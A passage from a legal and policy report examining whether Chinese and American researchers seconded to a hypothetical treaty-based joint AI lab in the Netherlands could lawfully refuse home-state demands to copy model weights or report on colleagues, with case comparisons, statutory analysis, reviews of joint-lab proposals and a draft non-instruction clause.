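The United States has also threatened Americans with prosecution for doing international work. On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order allowing sanctions on people involved in the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans or of allies such as Israel. The United States is not a member of the court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences.

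The United States first sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of 2025 it had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three prosecutors. None of them was American, but US sanctions law bars Americans anywhere in the world from providing services to a sanctioned person. The ordinary work of an American lawyer in the prosecutor's office counts as such a service. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

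In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that American staff at the court had received legal advice that they risked arrest if they went home. It also reported that several senior officials had left. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor who worked on the court's Darfur investigation, sued the administration that month. The Treasury then reportedly gave him a licence to continue his work.

Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, two American human rights advocates who had helped the prosecutor's office, sued in Maine. In July 2025 a federal judge ruled that the order probably violated the First Amendment, because it stopped them from speaking to the prosecutor about matters unrelated to the United States or Israel. The judge barred the government from enforcing the order against the two advocates, but the ruling did not protect other Americans in the same position.

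This pressure was unusual because the home state wanted its nationals to stop working rather than pass on information, so refusing meant continuing to do their jobs. The court's founding treaty obliges member states to respect the independence of its staff, but the United States has never joined the treaty and so has made no such promise.

American staff got their best protection from U.S. constitutional law, as Ozonoff and Hinton had four decades earlier. But Iverson and the two advocates had to identify themselves and sue their own government to get it.

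### The cases compared

| Case | Form of pressure | Legal basis | Did the person refuse? | Who protected them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans at the UN, 1952–53 | Official questioning, then dismissal by the UN | US subpoenas and the UN's staff rules | Yes, they declined to answer | UN tribunal, backed by the International Court of Justice | Eleven won money but not their jobs |
| Duberg and three colleagues at UNESCO | Loyalty questionnaires and hearings | Executive Order 10422 | Yes | ILO tribunal, backed by the International Court of Justice | Compensation but no new contracts |
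| Ozonoff and Hinton | Loyalty clearance before hiring | Executive Order 10422 | Ozonoff refused a second check; Hinton applied, then sued | US federal courts | The courts stopped the programme |
| Soviet staff at the UN | Short terms, salary deductions and reported KGB requests | Mainly the state's control over careers | Rarely on record; Yakimetz did | The host state gave Yakimetz asylum | Mostly unknown |
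| Wu Hongbo | None known | None | No, he acted willingly | Not applicable | No known penalty |
| Chinese staff at the AIIB | Alleged influence by the Party | Party discipline, if the allegation is true | Unknown | Nobody known | The bank denied it; Canada suspended its activity |
| Hungarians in EU institutions | Secret recruitment, with offers of money or career help | None known | At least one did | Nobody known | The Commission opened an inquiry |
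| Americans at the International Criminal Court | Threat of prosecution for their work | US sanctions law | Some sued and carried on | US federal courts and a Treasury licence | Protection for the people who sued |

The table cannot show how often refusal works, because successful secret pressure leaves no public record. It omits officials who copied a file for a security officer, but also those who quietly refused and suffered no consequences, so the missing cases may not all be ones where the pressure worked.

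Most of the known cases became public because somebody went to court, defected or made a mistake. Hungary's recruiters were careless, Wu told the story himself, and Meng Hongwei's disappearance came to light because his wife reported it to the French police. American cases are probably over-represented, because US citizens can sue their government over this kind of pressure and its loyalty programme operated under a published order. Pressure applied through a telephone call to a researcher's parents would be much harder to detect.

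## Could a secondee to a joint AI lab lawfully refuse?

Under the lab's rules and the host state's law, a secondee could lawfully refuse all four demands. An American could usually refuse under home law too, unless a court had ordered the help. A Chinese secondee probably could not, because Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law has no exception for international staff, although the law sets no penalty for simply declining to help. If the home state had promised in a treaty to respect the staff's independence, the demand would break that promise, but the secondee could not count on a home court to excuse the refusal. No court has decided such a case, so much of this answer is inferred from related laws and rulings.

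### Two secondees and one lab

Assume that several states, including China and the United States, have set up the lab by treaty in the Netherlands, which already hosts several international organizations. No such lab exists. The treaty copies both halves of Article 100 of the UN Charter, so staff may not take outside instructions and member states promise not to influence them. It also gives staff functional immunity, with no exception for a state's own nationals. The staff rules forbid staff to pass on unpublished information, even after they leave. Each secondee has a three-year letter of appointment from the lab.

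One secondee comes from a Chinese state research institute, which is holding a post open for the researcher's return. The researcher is neither a civil servant nor a Party member, and so has only the duties of an ordinary citizen and employee.

The other secondee comes from a US national laboratory and holds a security clearance. Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees. The statutory right to return that protects federal staff on transfer probably doesn't cover them. This secondee can return only on the terms the contractor has agreed to.

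### The four demands

In the table, "settled" means the answer follows from the text of a law or from a ruling, and "inferred" means it depends on a reading no court has confirmed. The column on the lab's rules needs no label because those rules are assumed.

| Demand | Does Chinese law require compliance? | Does US law require compliance? | Do the lab's rules forbid it? | Is it a crime in the host state? |
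|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Probably (inferred) | No (settled) | Yes | Yes (settled) |
| Report on research progress | Probably (inferred) | Not without a court order (settled) | Yes, for anything unpublished | Sometimes (inferred) |
| Report on colleagues | Probably (inferred) | Partly, for clearance holders (settled) | Yes, for what the secondee learns through work; probably for the rest | Probably, if a foreign state directs it (inferred) |
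| Answer questions after returning home | Probably (inferred) | Only under a subpoena or other order, perhaps with a privilege (inferred) | Yes, for anything unpublished | Perhaps, but with little practical effect (inferred) |

The "probably" in the Chinese column reflects disputes over whether intelligence work must be defensive and what "in accordance with law" means. Even if the defensive reading is correct, it would help a secondee least against a demand to report on colleagues.

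Under international law, China or the United States would break its promise to the lab by making any of the first three demands, whether or not the secondee complied. A demand made after the secondee has left is less clearly a breach, because the promise protects staff "in the discharge of their responsibilities" and a former employee no longer has any.

### Copying the weights

Copying the weights is the clearest case outside China. Under Dutch law, anyone who deliberately and without right copies non-public data from a computer can be jailed for up to a year. The offence covers insiders, so a secondee could commit it even if the lab had given them a password.

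Dutch law has included a heavier offence since 15 May 2025. Espionage law previously protected mainly state secrets, but it now also covers people who act for a foreign state knowing that they endanger certain important interests, including advanced technology and the safety of individuals. The maximum sentence is eight years in prison, or twelve in the most serious cases. A court would probably count an unreleased frontier model as advanced technology, but no published ruling has settled this.

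In July 2025 a Dutch court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML, the maker of chip-printing machines, to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with a contact in Russia. The main charge was breaching sanctions on Russia, so the case doesn't show how the new espionage offence would apply to a Chinese or American secondee.

The secondee probably could not escape conviction by arguing that home law required the copying. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, a legal obligation is a defence to assisting a foreign intelligence service only if it arises under British law. Dutch law has no equally specific clause, but its general defence for people who carry out a statutory duty most naturally refers to Dutch statutes. A threat to the secondee's family might support a separate defence of duress. Immunity would not help, because stealing from the lab is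 not part of the secondee's job.

Any prosecution would also need the lab's cooperation. The lab's access logs are part of its archives, which the host state's police could not search without consent. A director who feared a quarrel with a member state might prefer to dismiss the secondee quietly.

The American has no reason under home law to comply. Even a grand jury subpoena covers only what the witness possesses or controls, and the weights belong to the lab. The American's position on this demand is the simplest, because the lab's rules and host-state law require refusal and home law permits it.

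### Reporting on research progress

Reporting on progress is harder to judge because the information ranges from public results to confidential plans. Telling an officer what is in a published paper breaks no rule, but the lab's ban on disclosing unpublished information covers the date of the next training run.

EU law protects a trade secret if the information is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab committed to open science might struggle to prove commercial value, although potential value can be enough. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive provides civil remedies such as injunctions and damages, and leaves criminal penalties to each member state. The Netherlands punishes employees and former employees who reveal a company's secrets with up to six months in prison. It is doubtful whether an international organization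 counts as a company under that law.

The new Dutch espionage offence requires knowledge of a danger to a protected interest. Disclosing a detailed account of how an unreleased model was trained could well meet that test, but mentioning that a project is behind schedule probably would not. The secondee would have to judge this during a conversation that might seem innocent.

The American secondee is most likely to receive this demand as a routine office request. The home laboratory may ask for a progress report before it renews the leave agreement, and the Department of Energy's counterintelligence staff may want to talk to anyone who has worked with foreign scientists. Refusing either request carries no criminal penalty. But a contractor can decline to renew a leave agreement, and many American employees have no general protection against dismissal.

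### Reporting on colleagues

A 2025 German case suggests how a host state's courts might treat reports on colleagues. A court in Dresden sentenced Jian G., a former aide to a German member of the European Parliament, to four years and nine months in prison for spying for China. He had passed on documents from the Parliament and collected information on Chinese dissidents in Germany. German law differs from Dutch law, but the Dutch offence covers the safety of individuals, so a secondee whose report exposed a colleague's relatives to the police at home could well be prosecuted.

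The American case in the table is the difficult one. US clearance rules require a secondee who becomes close friends with a French colleague to report the friendship to the government. The lab's rules would probably allow that report, but they would forbid the secondee from answering if an investigator then asked what the colleague was working on.

The colleague's debts are a harder case. If the secondee learned of them while approving a salary advance, they are unpublished information known through the job. If the colleague mentioned them at dinner, the confidentiality rule doesn't clearly apply, but the broader rule on conduct in Article 100, which the lab's treaty copies, would probably still forbid the secondee from passing them on.

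### Questions after the return home

Once the secondee has gone home, only the lab's ban on revealing unpublished information still applies. An American court has come close to deciding whether a home court would respect that ban.

*Mary Jane Keeney, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (D.C. Circuit, 1954) arose from a Senate subcommittee's investigation of subversion. The subcommittee asked Keeney, a former UN employee, whether anyone in the State Department had helped her get her UN job. She replied that the UN Charter and Staff Rules did not allow her to answer, and she asked the UN Secretariat for a ruling. When the ruling came, she answered as far as it permitted. A jury convicted her of contempt of Congress.

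The appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial. All three judges agreed that the jury should not have heard prejudicial testimony about Keeney's alleged communist links. They disagreed about whether she had to answer:

- Judge Edgerton thought the Charter and the Staff Rules fully protected her silence. Forced disclosure of who influences appointments would, in his view, be inconsistent with the UN's independence.
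- Judge Prettyman thought the protection covered only data in UN files and information derived from them. If Keeney knew from a private source that somebody had helped her, she had to say so.
- Judge Danaher thought the case did not raise the question of privilege. Any privilege, he added, would cover only what she knew through her official position, "past or present".

The combined result, supported by two of the three judges, was that information from UN files was privileged and "could not legally be revealed", even by somebody who had already left the UN.

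Keeney's case is the best available authority for an American secondee on refusing to answer questions in the United States. It suggests a workable distinction under which the lab's training logs and plans would be privileged but gossip from a dinner party would not. Keeney's conduct is also a useful model, because she asked the organization for a ruling before she answered, and Prettyman thought a jury might not regard this as a refusal.

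The decision has limits. It concerned a question about hiring, asked by legislators, and the judges relied on the UN Charter. They did not ask whether the Charter had direct effect in American courts, which a judge would have to consider today. A lab outside the UN could cite only its own treaty and staff rules. The judges also disagreed about the immunity statute for international organizations. Edgerton thought Keeney's silence was within its "spirit if not the letter", while Danaher thought the statute didn't apply because nobody had taken legal action over anything she did in her job.

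Nothing comparable protects the Chinese secondee. The home institute may hold its ordinary interview for returning staff, and a state security officer can join it or ask for a separate one. The secondee could truthfully say that the lab's rules forbid an answer, but that is not a valid reason to refuse under Article 7. With the secondee back in China, the police can detain them for obstruction. Chinese law and the lab's rules conflict most directly here, and the lab has the least power to help.

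Much of what the secondee knows is also hard to classify as either a skill or a secret. After three years, a researcher will have learned which training methods waste time and how to spot a failing run. The EU directive gives no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly at work, so the home institute may benefit from the secondment without anyone breaking a rule. But an officer can also ask about a skill in order to learn a secret.

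Dutch prosecutors could do little about a disclosure made in Beijing or Washington. They would first have to show that Dutch law applied to it. China does not extradite its own citizens. The United States sometimes does, but it would be very unlikely to extradite someone for helping its own intelligence service. The former secondee would be at risk mainly when travelling to Europe.

### What each choice costs

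| Choice | Chinese secondee | American secondee |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse while at the lab | Possible workplace discipline; up to 15 days' detention on return if officials call it obstruction; possible exit ban and pressure on relatives | No penalty for refusing an informal request; possible harm to career or clearance |
| Comply while at the lab | Dismissal, and up to eight years in a Dutch prison for a serious case | The same |
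| Refuse after returning home | The same penalties as above, which police can now enforce at once | No penalty for refusing an informal request; possible contempt for defying a subpoena |
| Comply after returning home | Breach of confidentiality; possible civil claim and arrest on later travel | The same, though a court order would be a partial excuse |

The formal penalties favour refusal while the secondee is at the lab. Even for the Chinese researcher, 15 days' detention for refusing is much less than eight years in prison for disclosing. But this comparison leaves out how likely each outcome is. The lab may never discover that a secondee described its research plans over lunch, while the officer will know at once that the secondee has refused. A researcher with elderly parents in China might reasonably worry more about the chance that the authorities will call them than about an unlikely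 prosecution in the Netherlands.

Compliance harms the lab and perhaps colleagues, while the harm from refusal falls almost entirely on the secondee and the secondee's family. The law therefore gives the Chinese secondee good reasons to refuse but does not make refusal safe.

### Article 27 and the home state's excuse

If the Chinese secondee refuses and the authorities start proceedings, the secondee's obvious argument is that China promised not to influence the lab's staff and cannot punish someone for relying on that promise.

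Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, supports part of this argument. It provides that a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. However, the rule in Article 27 is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. The only exception, in Article 46, applies when a state joined a treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties.

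It is therefore settled that if the lab complained, neither China nor the United States could defend itself by citing its own law, whether the National Intelligence Law or a surveillance statute. The other member states could protest, claim compensation or use any dispute procedure in the lab's treaty.

But Article 27 governs what states owe one another, and it doesn't require a judge in Beijing or Washington to set aside a national statute. A state's courts can apply a conflicting statute even if this puts the state in breach of a treaty. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that Congress may override a treaty domestically, although the United States then breaks its obligation to its treaty partners. A secondee could therefore lose in a national court even if international law supported the refusal.

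### Why Article 103 doesn't fill the gap

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under "any other international agreement". This seems more promising at first, because it could easily be read as placing the independence of international staff above all other obligations.

Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other international agreements. A national intelligence law isn't an international agreement, so the article doesn't settle a conflict between that law and the Charter. If two UN members had agreed in a treaty that their nationals on the UN staff would report to both governments, Article 103 would apply and the Charter would prevail over the treaty.

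Article 103 also protects only obligations under the UN Charter itself. If a lab's founders copy Article 100 into a new treaty, the copied obligation has only the rank of that treaty. The same limit applies to the founding agreements of CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the lab were instead a subsidiary body of the UN, with staff appointed by the Secretary-General, Article 100 would apply directly. Article 103 would then protect it against other agreements, but still not against a national statute.

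Article 103 could even work against a separate lab. UN members must carry out binding decisions of the Security Council, and the International Court of Justice indicated in 1992 that this duty also takes priority over other treaties. If the Council ordered states to share information about a dangerous AI system, the lab's treaty would not give them a reason to refuse.

### What an American court would do with the treaty

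The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, together with federal statutes. However, courts can apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it needs no further act of Congress.

*Medellín v. Texas* is the main modern case on this distinction. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to consular help and had to provide a review of their cases. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) ruled for Texas, which executed Medellín that August.

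The Court looked mainly at the wording of the treaties. Under Article 94 of the Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice in cases to which it is a party. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, and held that it did not direct courts to act. Under the general test, quoted in Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide*, a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and is ratified on those terms.

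The second paragraph of a clause copied from Article 100 would use the same verb as the treaty provision in *Medellín*, because each member "undertakes to respect" the international character of the staff's work. An American judge who followed *Medellín* would probably find that this promise was not self-executing. The first paragraph is firmer, because it says staff "shall not" take instructions, but it is addressed to staff, not to courts. Neither conclusion is settled, because no court seems to have applied *Medellín* to such a clause.

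Courts tend to be more willing to apply a treaty's immunity provisions directly. In 1952 the Supreme Court of California held that the UN Charter's human rights articles were not self-executing, meaning that courts could not enforce them without legislation. It contrasted them with the articles stating that the UN "shall enjoy" legal capacity and immunities in each member's territory, which it thought clear enough for courts to apply. A secondee would therefore have a better chance relying on the lab's immunity article than on its non-instruction rule. If the President had designated the lab under the 1945 immunity statute, that statute would be safer to rely on than either, because it is already an act of Congress.

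The Supreme Court also gave great weight to the executive branch's reading of the treaties. In the secondee's case, the agency that made the demand would be part of the executive branch. Government lawyers could tell the court that the clause created no enforceable rights, and a judge would take that view seriously.

A presidential promise would not solve the problem. Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* explains that President Bush's memorandum could not make a non-self-executing duty binding on state courts unless Congress had authorized it. A President could still order federal agencies not to approach the lab's American staff, and the agencies would have to obey, but a successor could withdraw the order.

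Even a self-executing treaty has only the rank of a federal statute. If the two conflict, the later one prevails. Fox, Dubinsky and Roth cite *Breard v. Greene* (1998) for this later-in-time rule. In that case the Supreme Court held that a 1996 statute limited the right of a Paraguayan on death row in Virginia to rely on the treaty on consular relations.

The outcome could therefore depend on whether the treaty or the statute came later. If the Senate approved the lab's treaty in 2028, a self-executing clause would prevail over a surveillance power that Congress had enacted in 2008. If Congress then passed a new version of that power in 2030, the new law would prevail. Where they can, American courts avoid this outcome by interpreting the statute and the treaty so that both stand. A judge might decide, for example, that a general power to demand help from companies was not meant to cover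 an international organization's staff.

The form of the agreement also matters. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements* that the United States makes some international agreements as treaties and others as executive agreements. If the President brought the United States into the lab by an executive agreement without approval from Congress, a court would be unlikely to let the agreement override a statute.

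A treaty matters less to the American secondee because the government can compel so little that a treaty would need to override. The secondee can refuse an informal request without one. A treaty would help against a subpoena for the lab's information, an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or a contractor's attempt to discipline the secondee, although a private contractor would argue that the treaty's promise bound only the government.

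### What a Chinese court would do with the treaty

China's Constitution does not say where treaties rank. In *Some Thoughts and Recommendations for Stepping up Legislation in the Foreign-Related Field*, Liu lists the "inconclusive status" of treaties among the problems that Chinese legislators still have to address. Liu works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so the criticism also comes from inside China.

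Chinese courts sometimes use treaties. China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Courts Apply International Human Rights Treaties?* (2021) summarizes a study by Dai Ruijun, who found at least 57 cases up to November 2018 in which someone cited international human rights instruments. The parties raised them in 49 cases, and the courts responded in eight of these and avoided the question in the other 41. In one case, the court held that human rights treaties could not apply directly because the legislature first had to turn them into domestic law.

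The study includes a homicide case in which the court cited the Convention on the Rights of the Child alongside Chinese criminal law. The treaty and the statutes supported the same outcome in that case, whereas the secondee would need a court to apply a treaty against a national security law.

China's Foreign Relations Law took effect on 1 July 2023. Article 30 provides that China fulfils its treaty obligations in good faith and that treaties may not contravene the Constitution (English text in Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, describes this as the first explicit recognition in a Chinese statute that the Constitution ranks above treaties. The secondee needs to know whether a treaty ranks above an ordinary statute, which Article 30 does not specify.

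Article 31 makes matters worse. It requires the state to take steps to apply its treaties, but adds that applying them must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, calls this the law's most concerning provision, because the terms are vague and the authorities' view of what counts as harm may change. An intelligence officer would describe almost any request as a matter of national security, so the treaty would not be applied in exactly the cases the lab's founders wrote the clause to cover.

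Treaties clearly prevail in one area, civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. The Supreme People's Court (2023) issued an interpretation on treaties in such cases, in force since 1 January 2024. According to the court's announcement, translated by Du and Yang (2024) in *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues*, a treaty applies where it differs from Chinese law, unless China has made a reservation. But detention for obstruction is an administrative penalty and a prosecution is a criminal case, so the interpretation would cover neither. The interpretation also repeats the security exception, and bars judges from applying a treaty that would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests.

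### Does "in accordance with law" include treaties?

The secondee's best argument starts from Article 7 of the intelligence law, which requires citizens to help "in accordance with law". The Foreign Relations Law obliges China to perform its treaties in good faith, and China has promised in the lab's treaty not to seek to influence staff. A demand that breaks this promise is therefore not in accordance with law, and the secondee has no duty to meet it.

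Two other articles of the Foreign Relations Law strengthen the argument. Article 32 calls for China to apply its laws on foreign-related matters in conformity with the fundamental principles of international law. Article 36 provides that China gives immunities to international organizations and their officials under its laws and treaties. The secondee could cite both to argue that refusing the demand was an official act that Chinese law itself protects.

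A Chinese prosecutor would have several replies. Article 30 is addressed to the state and does not give citizens an explicit right to disobey. Article 31 limits treaties where security is at stake, and there is no reason to think that treaty immunities are exempt from that limit. Article 6 requires citizens to safeguard national security and interests "in the course of international exchanges and cooperation", and a secondment fits that description well. Under Article 8, people who harm national interests during such exchanges, in violation of this law or others, must be held accountable.

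The secondee's reading is defensible, since it gives the words "in accordance with law" some meaning and lets China keep its promises. But it is an inference, and no Chinese court appears to have tested it. The prosecutor's reading has more support in the text, above all in Article 31, and a Chinese judge would be very unlikely to put a foreign lab's treaty above the stated needs of state security. The secondee's argument may be more useful before any case begins, as a polite reason for refusing an officer who does not want a diplomatic dispute.

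### The same demand at a lab without immunity

Suppose instead that the lab is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the form the founders of the European Future AI Initiative have chosen. The lab is again in the Netherlands, and an officer again asks a secondee to copy the weights.

Neither China nor the United States would have promised the lab anything, so a secondee could not argue that either government's demand broke a treaty promise. Under the EDIC decision on EUR-Lex, a non-EU country may take part only if it is associated with an EU programme that supports digital transformation and the project needs its participation. Neither country appears to have such an association.

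| Body of law | Treaty-based lab | EDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's internal law | Forbids copying, under staff rules and an oath | Forbids copying, if the statutes or contract say so |
| Home-state law | Probably requires it in China; does not in the United States | The same |
| Host-state law | Makes copying a crime, but police need the lab's consent to search it | Makes copying a crime, and police can search with ordinary legal authority |
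| International law | Home state breaks its promise by asking; immunity covers the refusal | No promise and no immunity |

The refusal remains just as lawful in the Netherlands. Prosecutors might even find it easier to bring a case against someone who copied the weights, because the lab's premises and logs would have no special protection. That would also expose the lab's files to the host state's authorities.

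The Chinese secondee would lose the most if the lab were an EDIC rather than a treaty-based organization. At a treaty-based lab, the other member states would have a clear grievance if a Chinese court ignored the director's finding that the refusal was an official act. An EDIC's director could write a letter of support, but it would have no legal force in China. Little would change for the American secondee, because the right to turn down an informal request never depended on immunity. But the *Keeney* privilege would be much harder to claim without a treaty behind the confidentiality rule.

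A secondee from an EU member state could also rely on EU law, which takes priority over conflicting national law in national courts. An EDIC exists under EU law, so if its statutes contained a non-instruction rule, a French or Polish researcher could ask a court at home to respect it. Member states keep sole responsibility for national security, but in October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure outside EU law. The argument is weaker because the Commission annexes only certain parts of the statutes to its own decision, such as the seat and the rules on liability, and a clause on staff independence would not be among them. A national court might therefore treat the clause as a private rule of the consortium, without the rank of EU law.

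## What rules would let a secondee refuse safely?

A secondee can refuse safely only if the home state gives up its legal claim to their help and the lending employer can't punish them for refusing. Either protection may fail, so the secondee also needs another job available and a right to live outside the home state. A treaty, a domestic statute and an employment agreement could together provide most of this. Most published proposals for joint AI labs focus on funding, computing power and voting, and pay little attention to what a researcher should do if a security officer asks for help.

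### What the proposals provide for staff

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged lab, so neither would have to fear falling behind. Researchers would exchange ideas freely, and the paper calls leaks between the two rivals "a feature". It does not discuss who would employ the researchers, what oath they would take or how they should answer a government that asked about a colleague.

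Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) treat leaks as a danger in *A Joint International AI Lab*, a design paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The paper covers ways to protect research secrets and prevent unauthorized access, according to a summary by the news site PYMNTS. It uses the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens as a precedent. Those labs are a good model for controlling what leaves a building, but AI researchers remember much of the valuable material when they leave work.

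Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.) An American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat's system for its first 15 years, and other companies developed the technology under contract. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that the project similarly hire one or more AI companies to do the research. The note's draft treaty suggests rules to keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but has no such rule for the people who build it.

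Neither text discusses how contracting out the work would change the staff's legal position. The researchers would work for a private company, probably an American one, and would not be international civil servants. They would take no oath unless the contract required one, and the company could still receive American surveillance directives.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies pool their resources and "call home" leading researchers. Members could contribute talent as well as money, data or computing power, and their access to the results would depend on how much they gave. A state that supplies researchers in return for access has more or less lent them, but the blueprint does not discuss secondment, loyalty or spying by staff. Abecassis and colleagues expect researchers to join "in the service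 of their homelands and of humanity", and an intelligence officer who wanted the model weights would appeal to the wish to serve one's homeland.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, deals more directly with hiring and security. It rejects the nationality requirements that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose to impose on its staff. Full members, but not partial members, would have access to the most sensitive work. The lab would protect whistleblowers and might introduce wide security clearances and more vetting if its models became dangerous enough. But the plan also depends on scientists taking new techniques back to their home institutions, so the lab could not simply tell returning staff to say nothing.

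### Promises by the home state

A non-instruction clause, in which governments promise not to instruct the lab's staff, would supply a commitment that the legal form of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) lacks. The clause should also fill two gaps in Article 100 of the UN Charter. It should cover a government officer who only asks questions, and it should set a penalty for states that break the promise, such as losing access to the lab's models. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest penalties for misconduct by members, ranging from suspended voting rights to expulsion for unauthorized technology transfer.

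States sometimes agree on such measures. The London think tank Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. States would probably hesitate much longer over one disputed phone call. The clause also would not bind a state outside the lab, and a court in the secondee's home state could still apply a conflicting statute.

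A domestic statute would protect the secondee in the home country's courts. China could pass one saying that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law does not apply to information a citizen obtains through the lab, even if the security exception in its Foreign Relations Law implies otherwise. The secondee would then no longer have to persuade a Chinese judge to put a treaty above national security. The United States would need to change less, mainly its clearance rules and the surveillance court's power to direct a "specified person" to help.

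States have already accepted a similar exemption. China and most other parties to the 1946 convention on UN immunities exempt their own nationals on the UN staff from national service. A state that excuses citizens from conscription while they work for the UN could also let them decline an intelligence officer's request while they work for a lab. An exemption for lab staff would not stop pressure that has no legal basis, such as a call to a researcher's parents. A legislature could also repeal the exemption, but a duty to give the lab a year's notice would at least allow staff time to leave.

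Immunity matters if the authorities prosecute the secondee anyway. The Mazilu ruling covers only UN experts, and states can enter reservations, but a lab's treaty could grant its own staff immunity and ban reservations. It could use the wording of the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities, which protects EU staff for their official acts in every member state "whatever their nationality", and add that refusing a government's demand is an official act. But even clear wording may not prevent an arrest, as Akay's case in Turkey showed.

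Immunity against a non-EU home state would need a treaty. Treaties take a long time to negotiate, so Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a joint undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research. EuroHPC took this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. Chatham House, by contrast, says CERN's treaty status and immunities help insulate it from political pressure. A lab could start quickly under EU law and negotiate a treaty later, much as Intelsat worked under interim agreements for almost nine years. The lab's first researchers, however, would lack the treaty's protection.

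A ban on questioning secondees after they return would address the period that Article 100 covers least. It would have to cover routine interviews, such as those that some Chinese institutes must hold with staff who return from long postings. A total ban would not work, because institutes lend researchers partly to learn from them when they come back. Instead, the lab could give each departing secondee a written list of subjects they may discuss, and the home state could promise to ask about nothing else for three years. By then, much of what the secondee knew about unreleased models would be out of date. A state could break this promise more easily than any of the others, because nobody from the lab would be present at the questioning.

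### The employer and the career at home

The lending employer can punish a refusal without using any intelligence law, so it should sign a promise of its own before the secondment starts. The European Commission already requires lending employers to report conflicts of interest. A joint lab could also ask the employer to lend the secondee for a single fixed term with no annual extensions, to accept no private reports on the lab's work, and not to discipline the secondee for obeying the lab's rules. If the employer demoted a secondee within two years of a refusal, the agreement could require it to prove it had another reason.

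An American contractor that broke such an agreement would face an ordinary contract claim. A Chinese institute has its own duties to assist state security, so its agreement would offer little protection unless the domestic exemption also covered the institute.

If the lab hired the researcher directly, there would be no lending employer. No government could block an extension as the Soviet Union did with Yakimetz, and the lab alone would decide on pay and promotion. The researcher would still have relatives at home and the duties of a citizen, and would have to give up a secure post for a temporary one. Many good candidates would turn the job down. Unpaid leave is a possible compromise. The researcher would owe the institute no work or reports during the leave but would keep a right to return, much like US federal employees who transfer to international organizations.

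A right to return does little for a secondee who can't safely go home. The Americans whom the UN and UNESCO dismissed in the 1950s won compensation but didn't get their jobs back, so a lab should guarantee a post in advance. The lab or a partner institute could employ the person for five years and cover lost pension contributions, and the host state could grant residence to the whole household. At €120,000 a year, five years' pay would cost €600,000 a person, so ten cases would cost €6 million, or about 0.6% of a €1 billion budget.

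Deciding who qualifies would be harder than finding the money. Security officers are unlikely to put their demands in writing, so a panel that insisted on documents would reject most genuine claims, but one that accepted any plausible account would attract people who only wanted a residence permit. Even a generous scheme could not protect parents who stayed in the home country.

### Reporting an approach

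A duty to report approaches would close a gap in the UN's rules and help the lab notice when an officer was contacting its staff one by one. A secondee could also cite the duty in reply, and an officer who expects the lab to hear about the conversation may end it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a reporting channel for technical staff in a US government project who see a safety risk, which is a different problem from refusing a government's demand. A surrogate would represent them to keep them anonymous, and the process would have to resolve the concern as well as record it. Whistleblower protection could cover anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

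A joint lab could use the same kind of surrogate, as long as the surrogate was not from the reporter's home state and did not answer to an assembly in which that state voted. Even then, if a lab with only three Polish researchers protested to Warsaw, the Polish authorities could probably identify the reporter, so the lab might have to wait until it could raise several incidents together.

A strict duty to report requests could also harm the staff it was meant to protect. If Chinese secrecy law forbade a researcher to mention a request, a lab that dismissed people for not reporting would punish the researcher for obeying the law. Until the home state exempts such reports from its secrecy laws, staff should have a right to report but no duty. They should also have a right to ask for less access to sensitive work without giving a reason.

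### A model clause

A treaty article that combines the main remedies could be quite short:

1. No member shall ask or require a staff member to disclose, copy or obtain the laboratory's unpublished information, or to report on other staff, except through the Director. "Member" includes a member's agencies and any employer in its territory that lends staff to the laboratory. "Staff member" includes secondees and people on loan.
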